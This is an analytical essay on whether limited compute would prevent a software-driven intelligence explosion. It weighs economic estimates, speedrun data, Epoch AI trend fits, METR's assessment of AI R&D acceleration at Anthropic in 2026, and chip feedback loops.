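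If the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but σ drops from 2.58 to about zero. It would therefore be unwise to be confident in the 2.58 estimate, though the near-zero estimate depends on the constant ratio. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They say that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

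### The case for a weaker bottleneck

Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that economists' estimates overstate how severe the bottleneck would be. The main estimate he discusses measures how well workers can replace machines in manufacturing plants. Researchers without chips can do more than factory workers without machines, because they can still reread old results, look for bugs or design better tests. The economic data also cover only modest changes in the mix of workers and machines, so they provide little evidence about a thousandfold rise in labour.

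AI researchers might be better than people as well as more numerous. They could choose more promising experiments, make each one smaller and stop the failures sooner. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, this would raise x, the benefit from extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers are no better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If x rose tenfold, a company could run the equivalent of ten times as many near-frontier experiments on the same chips.

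Better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to research then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The compute bottleneck disappears, and an explosion again requires only r > 1.

Whitfill and Wu argue that an improvement in algorithms raises the effective compute of research and of the frontier training run by the same proportion. If experiments must keep up with the frontier, the two gains cancel and E doesn't change. A company could avoid this by keeping its best model at the same capability and using every software gain to reduce the compute needed to train and run it. It would get more AI researchers and more experiments, but the researchers would be no smarter. To train a more capable model, it would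 have to let the frontier move again.

The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to match the effective size of frontier models. Davidson's evidence that they don't is the steady software progress he cited in his exchange with Josephson. But companies hired rapidly over the same period, and the extra staff may have made up for the shortage of near-frontier experiments.

An intermediate outcome seems more likely than either extreme. Suppose the compute needed per experiment falls half as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. If experiments and researchers are complements, research effort will eventually grow only as fast as the number of experiments, and the threshold for an explosion rises from r = 1 to r = 2.

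### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and noted the hardware. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the models trained on one machine with eight chips. The FlashAttention experiments took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

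Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they do the same math more efficiently and researchers can check them in a few steps. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, which splits a large model across chips, used hardware about 600 times as fast as the transformer team's.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute limit. About half used less compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half used hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

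But among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total used to develop each one rose 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips became cheaper. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. If OpenAI devoted half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 to such projects, it could run about 850 at once, which a million AI researchers would have to share.

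The compute behind a typical discovery grew each year by only half the factor that frontier training runs did, so it has been shrinking relative to the frontier, which supports Davidson in one respect. Its growth also doesn't prove that discoveries need more compute every year. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more, and he expects they would run smaller tests and stop them earlier if chips were scarce.

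His totals exclude failed experiments and, for most innovations, the later work that showed they still helped at scale. He also had no data on closed models or post-training. The findings are good evidence that people can invent useful methods with modest hardware, but much weaker evidence about how much compute a company needs before it can rely on those methods in a frontier run.

### Speed-running contests

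The NanoGPT speedrun is an example of progress when each experiment takes very little compute. Since 2024, contestants in this public contest have competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed prediction error fastest on eight H100s. *Aster* (2026) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds by early 2026, a 28-fold speedup on the same hardware. The AI system presented in the paper took off the last 1.6 seconds.

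Some of the ideas worked at much larger scales. Contestants developed Muon, an optimiser since used to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as METR noted in April 2026. But Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the other tricks probably won't scale.

The contest also exaggerates the current pace, because contestants could draw on years of earlier research. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, according to the essay on the "dark energy" of AI progress. That is close to the 1.58-fold a year implied by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for runs of 10^18 FLOP. The gains were about the same size for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so these improvements don't depend much on scale.

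We can use this rate to test the argument that software makes experiments cheaper. If the cost of a small training run falls 1.6-fold a year and the cost of running an AI researcher falls 2.5-fold, as Tadepalli estimates, experiments get cheaper about half as fast as AI researchers do, on a logarithmic scale. That is the intermediate case, in which r must exceed 2. Both rates are uncertain, and smarter researchers would lower the requirement by learning more from each run.

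AI agents now compete too, and they use a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs on about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 per cent. At $2 an hour, the compute cost about $14,000 for each 1 per cent cut in steps.

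For comparison, METR estimated in July 2026 that a 1 per cent gain in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That figure excludes the cost of the chips people used, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the agents replaced human judgement with extra experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to replace extra experiments with better judgement.

### What happens if compute growth slows

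Whitfill and colleagues worked out the consequences if experiment compute, and nothing else, determined how fast algorithms improve. They measured capability by METR's time horizon and assumed that it depends on effective compute. In their model, when experiment compute grows steadily, software settles into growth at λ/β times the same logarithmic rate. Training compute and software then both follow the growth in total research compute, and so does the horizon:

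growth of horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here, s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. If compute stops growing, software keeps improving for a while, but more and more slowly.

They checked one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the horizon rose along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with an s of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels, and they don't consider two families decisive evidence.

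The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the past trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays would be longer.

This forecast is not evidence against a software-only explosion, because its model assumes from the start that one cannot happen, as Whitfill and colleagues say. It does show how much the result depends on that assumption. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they let staff grow only 1.6-fold a year, and an AI workforce could grow much faster. Past data cannot show which view is right, because compute and staff grew together throughout.

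### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies measure directly how well labour substitutes for compute, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both, which would be cheaper still.

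The survey would detect a severe bottleneck but not a mild one. If σ were near 0, managers would report almost no gain from extra labour. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour speeds up research 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.40-fold if σ is 0.83. No manager could tell these apart, although the speed-up has no upper limit in the first case and cannot exceed 32-fold in the second. Telling the mild cases apart requires a much larger increase in labour. With 1,000 times the labour, research speeds up 32-fold if σ is 1 and 10-fold if σ is 0.83, a difference that an experiment could detect.

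Only AI labour can vary that much, so tests with agents look the most promising. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment built for this kind of test. A research agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. It can see what each step costs and must decide how to spend the rest. When the money runs out, any training run in progress stops. Researchers can change the budget while keeping the task the same and measure how the results change. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary agent labour separately.

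Such tests use small models, so they cannot show whether experiments must grow as frontier models do. To find out, researchers would have to take methods that looked good in small runs and count how many still help in a very large one. Only the largest companies have enough chips to do this, and their records of derisking runs probably already contain much of the answer.

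## Did progress in 2025 and 2026 speed up without faster growth in training compute?

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a partial view of such internal records. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR's staff concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Together with the public record since late 2024, this makes 2025 and 2026 a rough natural experiment. If capability speeds up while training compute keeps growing at its old pace, something else must explain the change. The experiment is rough because companies were also using more compute for everything besides the final training run.

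### GPT-5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI provided the clearest public case. It released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. GPT-5 was more capable, although Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute. If GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, as Anson Ho's comparison suggests, it took roughly 10^26 FLOP, or 5 times as much as GPT-4. If OpenAI had increased its training compute fivefold every year after GPT-4, it would have reached nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute by the time it released GPT-5.

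The capability scale in the *Rosetta Stone* paper gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from software. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. The paper estimates that five times the compute adds 0.27 units, about a quarter of the rise, and that software progress adds 0.297 units a year, or 0.72 over the 29 months between the two models. The total of 0.99 is close to the actual rise, but this is not an independent check, since both rates come from models of the same period.

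A quarter is probably too low an estimate of compute's total contribution. OpenAI advanced the frontier without a larger final training run, but it used more chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and inference. GPT-5 may also have learned from the outputs of larger models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the same change across the whole industry. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI then fitted the curves to only the earlier models and checked how well each one predicted the models of the next six months.

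Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; METR's time horizon; and an index of maths tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as the others. Several curves that steepen over time fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

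The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. Still, the result fits a pattern, since the three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

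Epoch AI does not claim to know what caused the speed-up, because several changes arrived within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and the compute per answer rose. The added reinforcement learning and the higher compute per answer both use compute that a count of pre-training FLOP would miss. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending.

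By the spring of 2026 it was unclear whether progress had sped up a second time. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would have been no better than GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so few were left that could show the limits of its abilities.

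### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment uses far better data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, staff numbers, measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning efficiency, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents.

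The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which is based on benchmark results. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

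That baseline already includes the first year of reasoning models, so the doubling comes on top of part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. However, the two figures cannot simply be multiplied, because the baseline mixes the old trend with the new one.

Much of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the old pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Including them raises the estimate to 1.9, from the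 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the findings, outlines the reasoning that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted so long.

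If Anthropic's progress has sped up to 1.9 times its old pace and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI adds 0.72 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. This would be a large effect for systems that mostly act as assistants. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps people do research but does not yet make very significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw signs that it could soon.

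### How much weight the doubling can bear

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it takes METR's choice of models and method as given. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration was 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been underestimated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

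If the 80 per cent still applied, a speed-up of 1.4 times would put the AI contribution at about 0.3 times the old pace. That is no higher than the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Researchers whose conclusions go against their own expectations deserve some extra credence, but most of the evidence that persuaded them is secret.

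Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would directly show how fast Anthropic's software has improved, and most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR concedes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

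Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. In the statement, carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would amount to "a roadmap for others to go faster". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

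AECI also covers only tasks with answers that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of AECI's benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure. METR lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as another possible source of error. It also gives reasons why the true acceleration might be higher, including that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and that AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved in practice.

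Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's chat system, those using its best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

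Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between these estimates and 2, but the gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed it.

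Progress at Anthropic probably sped up, and two organisations with access to the data estimate that its pace about doubled. But they used much the same data, and the public figures are consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling.

### What steady growth in training compute leaves open

METR found that training compute did not start growing faster. The evidence does not show that compute contributed nothing to the recent progress, or that progress would have continued on a fixed stock of chips.

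Training compute kept growing, so it kept adding to capability. Suppose compute supplied a share c of progress before the acceleration, and total progress then became a times as fast while compute grew at its old rate. Compute's share of progress would fall to c/a, and software progress would have to become (a − c)/(1 − c) times as fast to supply the rest. If c is 0.5 and a is 2, software progress would have to triple.

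The table applies this to the earlier estimates of software progress, with training compute growing 5-fold a year throughout.

| Software gain per year before | Compute's share before | Software gain needed for 1.4× total progress | Software gain needed for 1.9× total progress | Compute's share at 1.9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 59% | 9× | 34× | 31% |
| 6× | 47% | 23× | about 130× | 25% |
| 10× | 41% | 48× | about 340× | 22% |

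So training compute would still supply between a fifth and a third of progress at the faster pace. The required software gains are very large, and at 1.9, two of the three are far above the top of Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year. Anthropic's software may really be improving that quickly, or benchmark points may have become easier to gain, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises scores much faster than it raises general ability. The calculation also assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, an assumption that is weakest for the kind of task that AECI contains. The size of the required gains is a reason to favour the lower estimates of the acceleration.

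Whether progress would have continued on fixed hardware depends largely on experiment compute, and Anthropic had more of that every month. Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending has been growing 4-fold a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI, so Anthropic could afford still more compute. 80,000 Hours also notes that Anthropic is using more compute, though METR looks for the cause of the speed-up in other factors.

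The public report doesn't include a growth rate for experiment compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway. So experiment compute may have grown faster than before, even though training compute did not.

To see how much experiment compute could matter, suppose that research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI raises research labour 10-fold in a year and experiment compute grows 4-fold, effort rises by the square root of 40, or about 6.3-fold. Compute provides 38 per cent of that increase on a logarithmic scale. If experiment compute did not grow, effort would rise only 3.2-fold.

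During the past year, Anthropic could also give more chips to both its AI agents and its experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, it would have had to take them from one to give to the other.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The finding is also weak evidence about progress without more chips, because it concerns a company that expects to keep adding them.

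### Was Claude Mythos Preview simply a larger run?

The jump at Claude Mythos Preview is the most visible part of the acceleration. The online essay *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* (2026) converts the model's gain over Opus 4.6 on the capabilities index into about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. Mythos Preview was announced only two months after Opus 4.6 was released, so the essay infers a dramatic acceleration.

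An unusually large training run could produce such a jump without any change in the pace of research. A company whose revenue is growing 10-fold a year could pay for one, but could not increase the size of its runs that much every few months. If that is what happened, Mythos Preview is a single point above an unchanged trend.

The dates support part of this explanation. Dario Amodei wrote in an October post, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the two models must have existed at about the same time. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic's researchers achieved in two months, and looks more like the difference between a cheaper model and a more expensive one.

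But size alone probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Whitfill and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.45 within model families, which implies that 2.9 doublings of the horizon take about 80 times the compute, or roughly three years of normal growth. The true factor could be far from 80, because the exponent comes from much smaller open models and the 87 hours was converted rather than measured directly. Anthropic has not published the training compute of either model.

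The later models are stronger evidence against the explanation. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off, Anthropic's progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards, from a higher starting point. According to Mowshowitz, METR's scores for the three internal models do not fit that pattern. METR also saw Anthropic's training compute figures before it ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. A large run may well have produced part of the jump in early 2026, but it does not explain the whole year well.

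### From a doubling to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra draws the strongest conclusions from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years and believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

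Since growth in training compute did not speed up, she infers that the doubling required software progress to speed up by more than a factor of 2. She estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so labour must rise by the square of the gain in software progress, or 4- to 9-fold.

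Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need ever more help just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on an uplift of about 10-fold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. She stresses that giving each researcher nine colleagues would help less, because ten people working in parallel achieve less than ten times what one would alone. Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

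METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends on her assumptions about chips, so the agreement between the polls and her estimate is less impressive than it looks. If labour made up a third of research spending, a 2- to 3-fold gain in software progress would require 8 to 27 times the labour. With equal weights on labour and chips and an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 between them, it would require about 6 to 42 times. Either chips constrain research only mildly, or AI's contribution is smaller than Cotra infers.

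She then argues that the acceleration could compound, since better models speed up the work on their successors. She writes that the naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year". Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year. If, for example, the pace doubled again after every two years' worth, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, and so on. All these later rounds together would fit into a single year.

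A single doubling of the pace could be part of a curve that keeps steepening or a shift to a faster straight line. Epoch AI found that two straight lines best described the public data to April 2026. For the pace to keep doubling, r would have to stay above 1 after allowing for chips, and a year of growth with a rising supply of chips cannot show that. Some forecasters still take the fast scenario seriously. Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, said after the report that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* (2026).

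Ramez Naam doubted in September that research itself had accelerated. His best evidence was that OpenAI's models had not recently improved on the company's real research tasks. This doesn't contradict METR's report, which came later and covered a different company. Both could be right if scores on well-specified tasks have been rising much faster than the ability to do research. In that case the doubling would be real but would do little to speed up research.

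On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's chips will stay in use, so the delay will not show how research would fare without them.

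## Does a past dominated by compute make a gradual takeoff more likely?

No AI company has tried to make progress on a fixed stock of chips, so forecasts of such a period rely on evidence from years when chips were multiplying. A sceptic of a software-only explosion can argue from those years to a gradual takeoff in six steps:

1. Most past gains in AI capability came from more compute.
2. Many of the software gains arrived only because training runs grew.
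3. On a fixed stock of hardware, both sources of progress would stall or slow sharply.
4. A huge increase in research effort by AI systems would not make up the loss, because research needs chips too.
5. Rapid progress therefore requires more hardware, which companies can add only as fast as factories, power supplies and investors allow.
6. So chips, power and money will set the pace of takeoff, and it will take years.

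Compute probably supplied between two-fifths and two-thirds of past progress. That may not be most of it, but the argument is nearly as strong if compute supplied only a large share. The claim that software gains needed larger runs is well supported for pre-training, and plausible but untested for post-training.

Gundlach and colleagues make the strongest case that progress would slow on fixed hardware. They think limits on compute, from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers would lose the gains that come with larger runs and find new methods harder to discover, because a method that greatly improves large runs may bring only modest gains in small ones. The switch to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain in their reconstruction. If progress depends on rare advances of that size, a company with fixed hardware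 could spend years on minor refinements.

### Shares and elasticities

Compute's share of past growth depends on how much each input grew, so it is a poor guide to what more research could achieve without more compute. Suppose a farm's harvest is proportional to the square root of the product of land and fertiliser, and the farmer uses ten times as much land and 20 per cent more fertiliser. On a logarithmic scale, land accounts for 93 per cent of the growth in the harvest. But 1 per cent more of either input would raise the harvest by about half a per cent, and a farmer who could not add land could still triple the harvest by using ten times as much fertiliser.

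That half a per cent is the elasticity of the harvest to each input. To forecast progress on fixed hardware, we need the elasticity of software progress to research effort, which we can't work out from compute's share of past progress.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback directly. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15 per cent to a 4-fold gain. The calculation is rough and the effect seems to be rising, but this shortfall is a better reason than compute's share of past progress to doubt that an explosion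 has begun.

A sceptic could still argue that the elasticity will fall, because extra research cannot fully replace experiments. Epoch AI made this argument in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, but knew of no good estimate of how far progress would get before compute became the bottleneck.

Progress could also stall because AI speeds up only some parts of the work, probably those where results are easy to check. If two processes each use half of a model's compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute use falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency less than doubles, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

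### A low starting pace and a large speed-up

On fixed hardware, effective compute would at first grow at 42 per cent of its former pace, judging by the figures for 2014 to 2023. That falls to 21 per cent if half of the software gain needed larger runs, and to about 3 per cent if we count only the pre-training gains that were the same at every run size, a factor of 2.6 in 11 years.

AI researchers would then speed up whatever software progress remained. The table shows these figures multiplied by the low, median and high initial speed-ups that Davidson and Houlden expect. A value of 1 means AI progresses as fast as it did while compute was growing.

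| Speed-up from AI researchers | No software gains needed larger runs | Half of them did | Only constant gains continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 2× | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 8× | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 32× | 13 | 6.7 | 1 |

If half of the software gains needed larger runs, a 4.8-fold speed-up would be enough to match the old pace with no new chips. Only the last column shows a clearly gradual takeoff for most speed-ups, and that column is too pessimistic because it leaves out better data and post-training.

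The speed-up is the less certain of the two numbers. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their model, the faster thinking speeds up software progress only 5.5-fold, because the supply of compute for experiments stays fixed. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work, which brings the total to 15-fold. Five AI researchers asked directly gave an average of 5-fold for all AI progress, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10-fold for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest gains.

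An initial speed-up also fades if r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If the loss of larger runs cut r to 0.35, the second doubling would take 109 days and the third more than a year. Software would improve about 6-fold in the first year, but the fourth doubling alone would take nearly four years, so further rapid progress would depend on more chips.

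However, Davidson and Houlden have already allowed for the loss of larger runs. They cut their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 because researchers had found easy gains at each new scale of hardware. They based the cut on image classification, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by one estimate but every 16 months by another that held capability fixed. That lowers r by 44 per cent, and Forethought's figures for language models at a fixed run size would lower it by 46 per cent. The language-model evidence therefore hardly changes their central r of 1.2, which also includes a deduction for diminishing returns in the years before full automation. It would matter more if the transformer were a one-off.

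### Whether existing chips are enough

Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems match experts and need about as much compute to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues also estimate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow another 100-fold over "months or years", whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. If running efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the 100-fold growth would take about five years, or less if the new workforce sped up the gains.

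If the first automated researchers needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, as Eth and Davidson think possible, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Research would still speed up as each copy needed less compute to run, but more gradually.

The effect of giving each researcher fewer chips is also uncertain. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers about working with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected progress to be only 40 per cent slower. This suggests that existing chips could support many more researchers. But automation would reduce compute per unit of labour by much more than a factor of ten. With 900 times the labour on the same chips, each unit of labour would have 1/900 as much compute.

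### When AI improves the chips

If software alone cannot sustain an acceleration, takeoff depends on hardware, which AI could also speed up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops in addition to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies that design chips, manufacture them or make the equipment to produce them, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips then run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running factories.

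| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough and leave regulation and conflict out of the odds. They put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent if the software and chip technology loops run together, and 90 per cent with all three. By these estimates, the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots and factories can build more robots and factories, doubling them doubles output, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above one for one. Scarce raw materials could reduce the returns, though innovation has so far more than made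 up for scarcity.

Historically, each doubling of total research input into chip technology produced roughly five doublings of performance per dollar. The future figure should be lower, because AI would increase the thinking that goes into research but not the laboratories and equipment, and because chips are closer to physical limits than before. Davidson and colleagues still think each doubling of input will probably produce more than one doubling of performance per dollar.

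A better chip design takes time to increase total computing power because factories have to produce it in quantity. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that producing as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. If a new design were twice as fast and went into production at once, total computing power would triple over the year rather than double, as it would with the old design. The advantage after a year would be only 1.5-fold. Gains from several such designs in quick succession would compound, but each design would take time to produce in quantity.

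In the gradual scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, all three loops are necessary. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast, because the physical limits are far away. In another scenario, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, and the hardware loops start slowly afterwards. In the fastest scenario, software gains of six orders of magnitude or more yield technology that shortens the delays in chip-making, so AI progress never visibly pauses.

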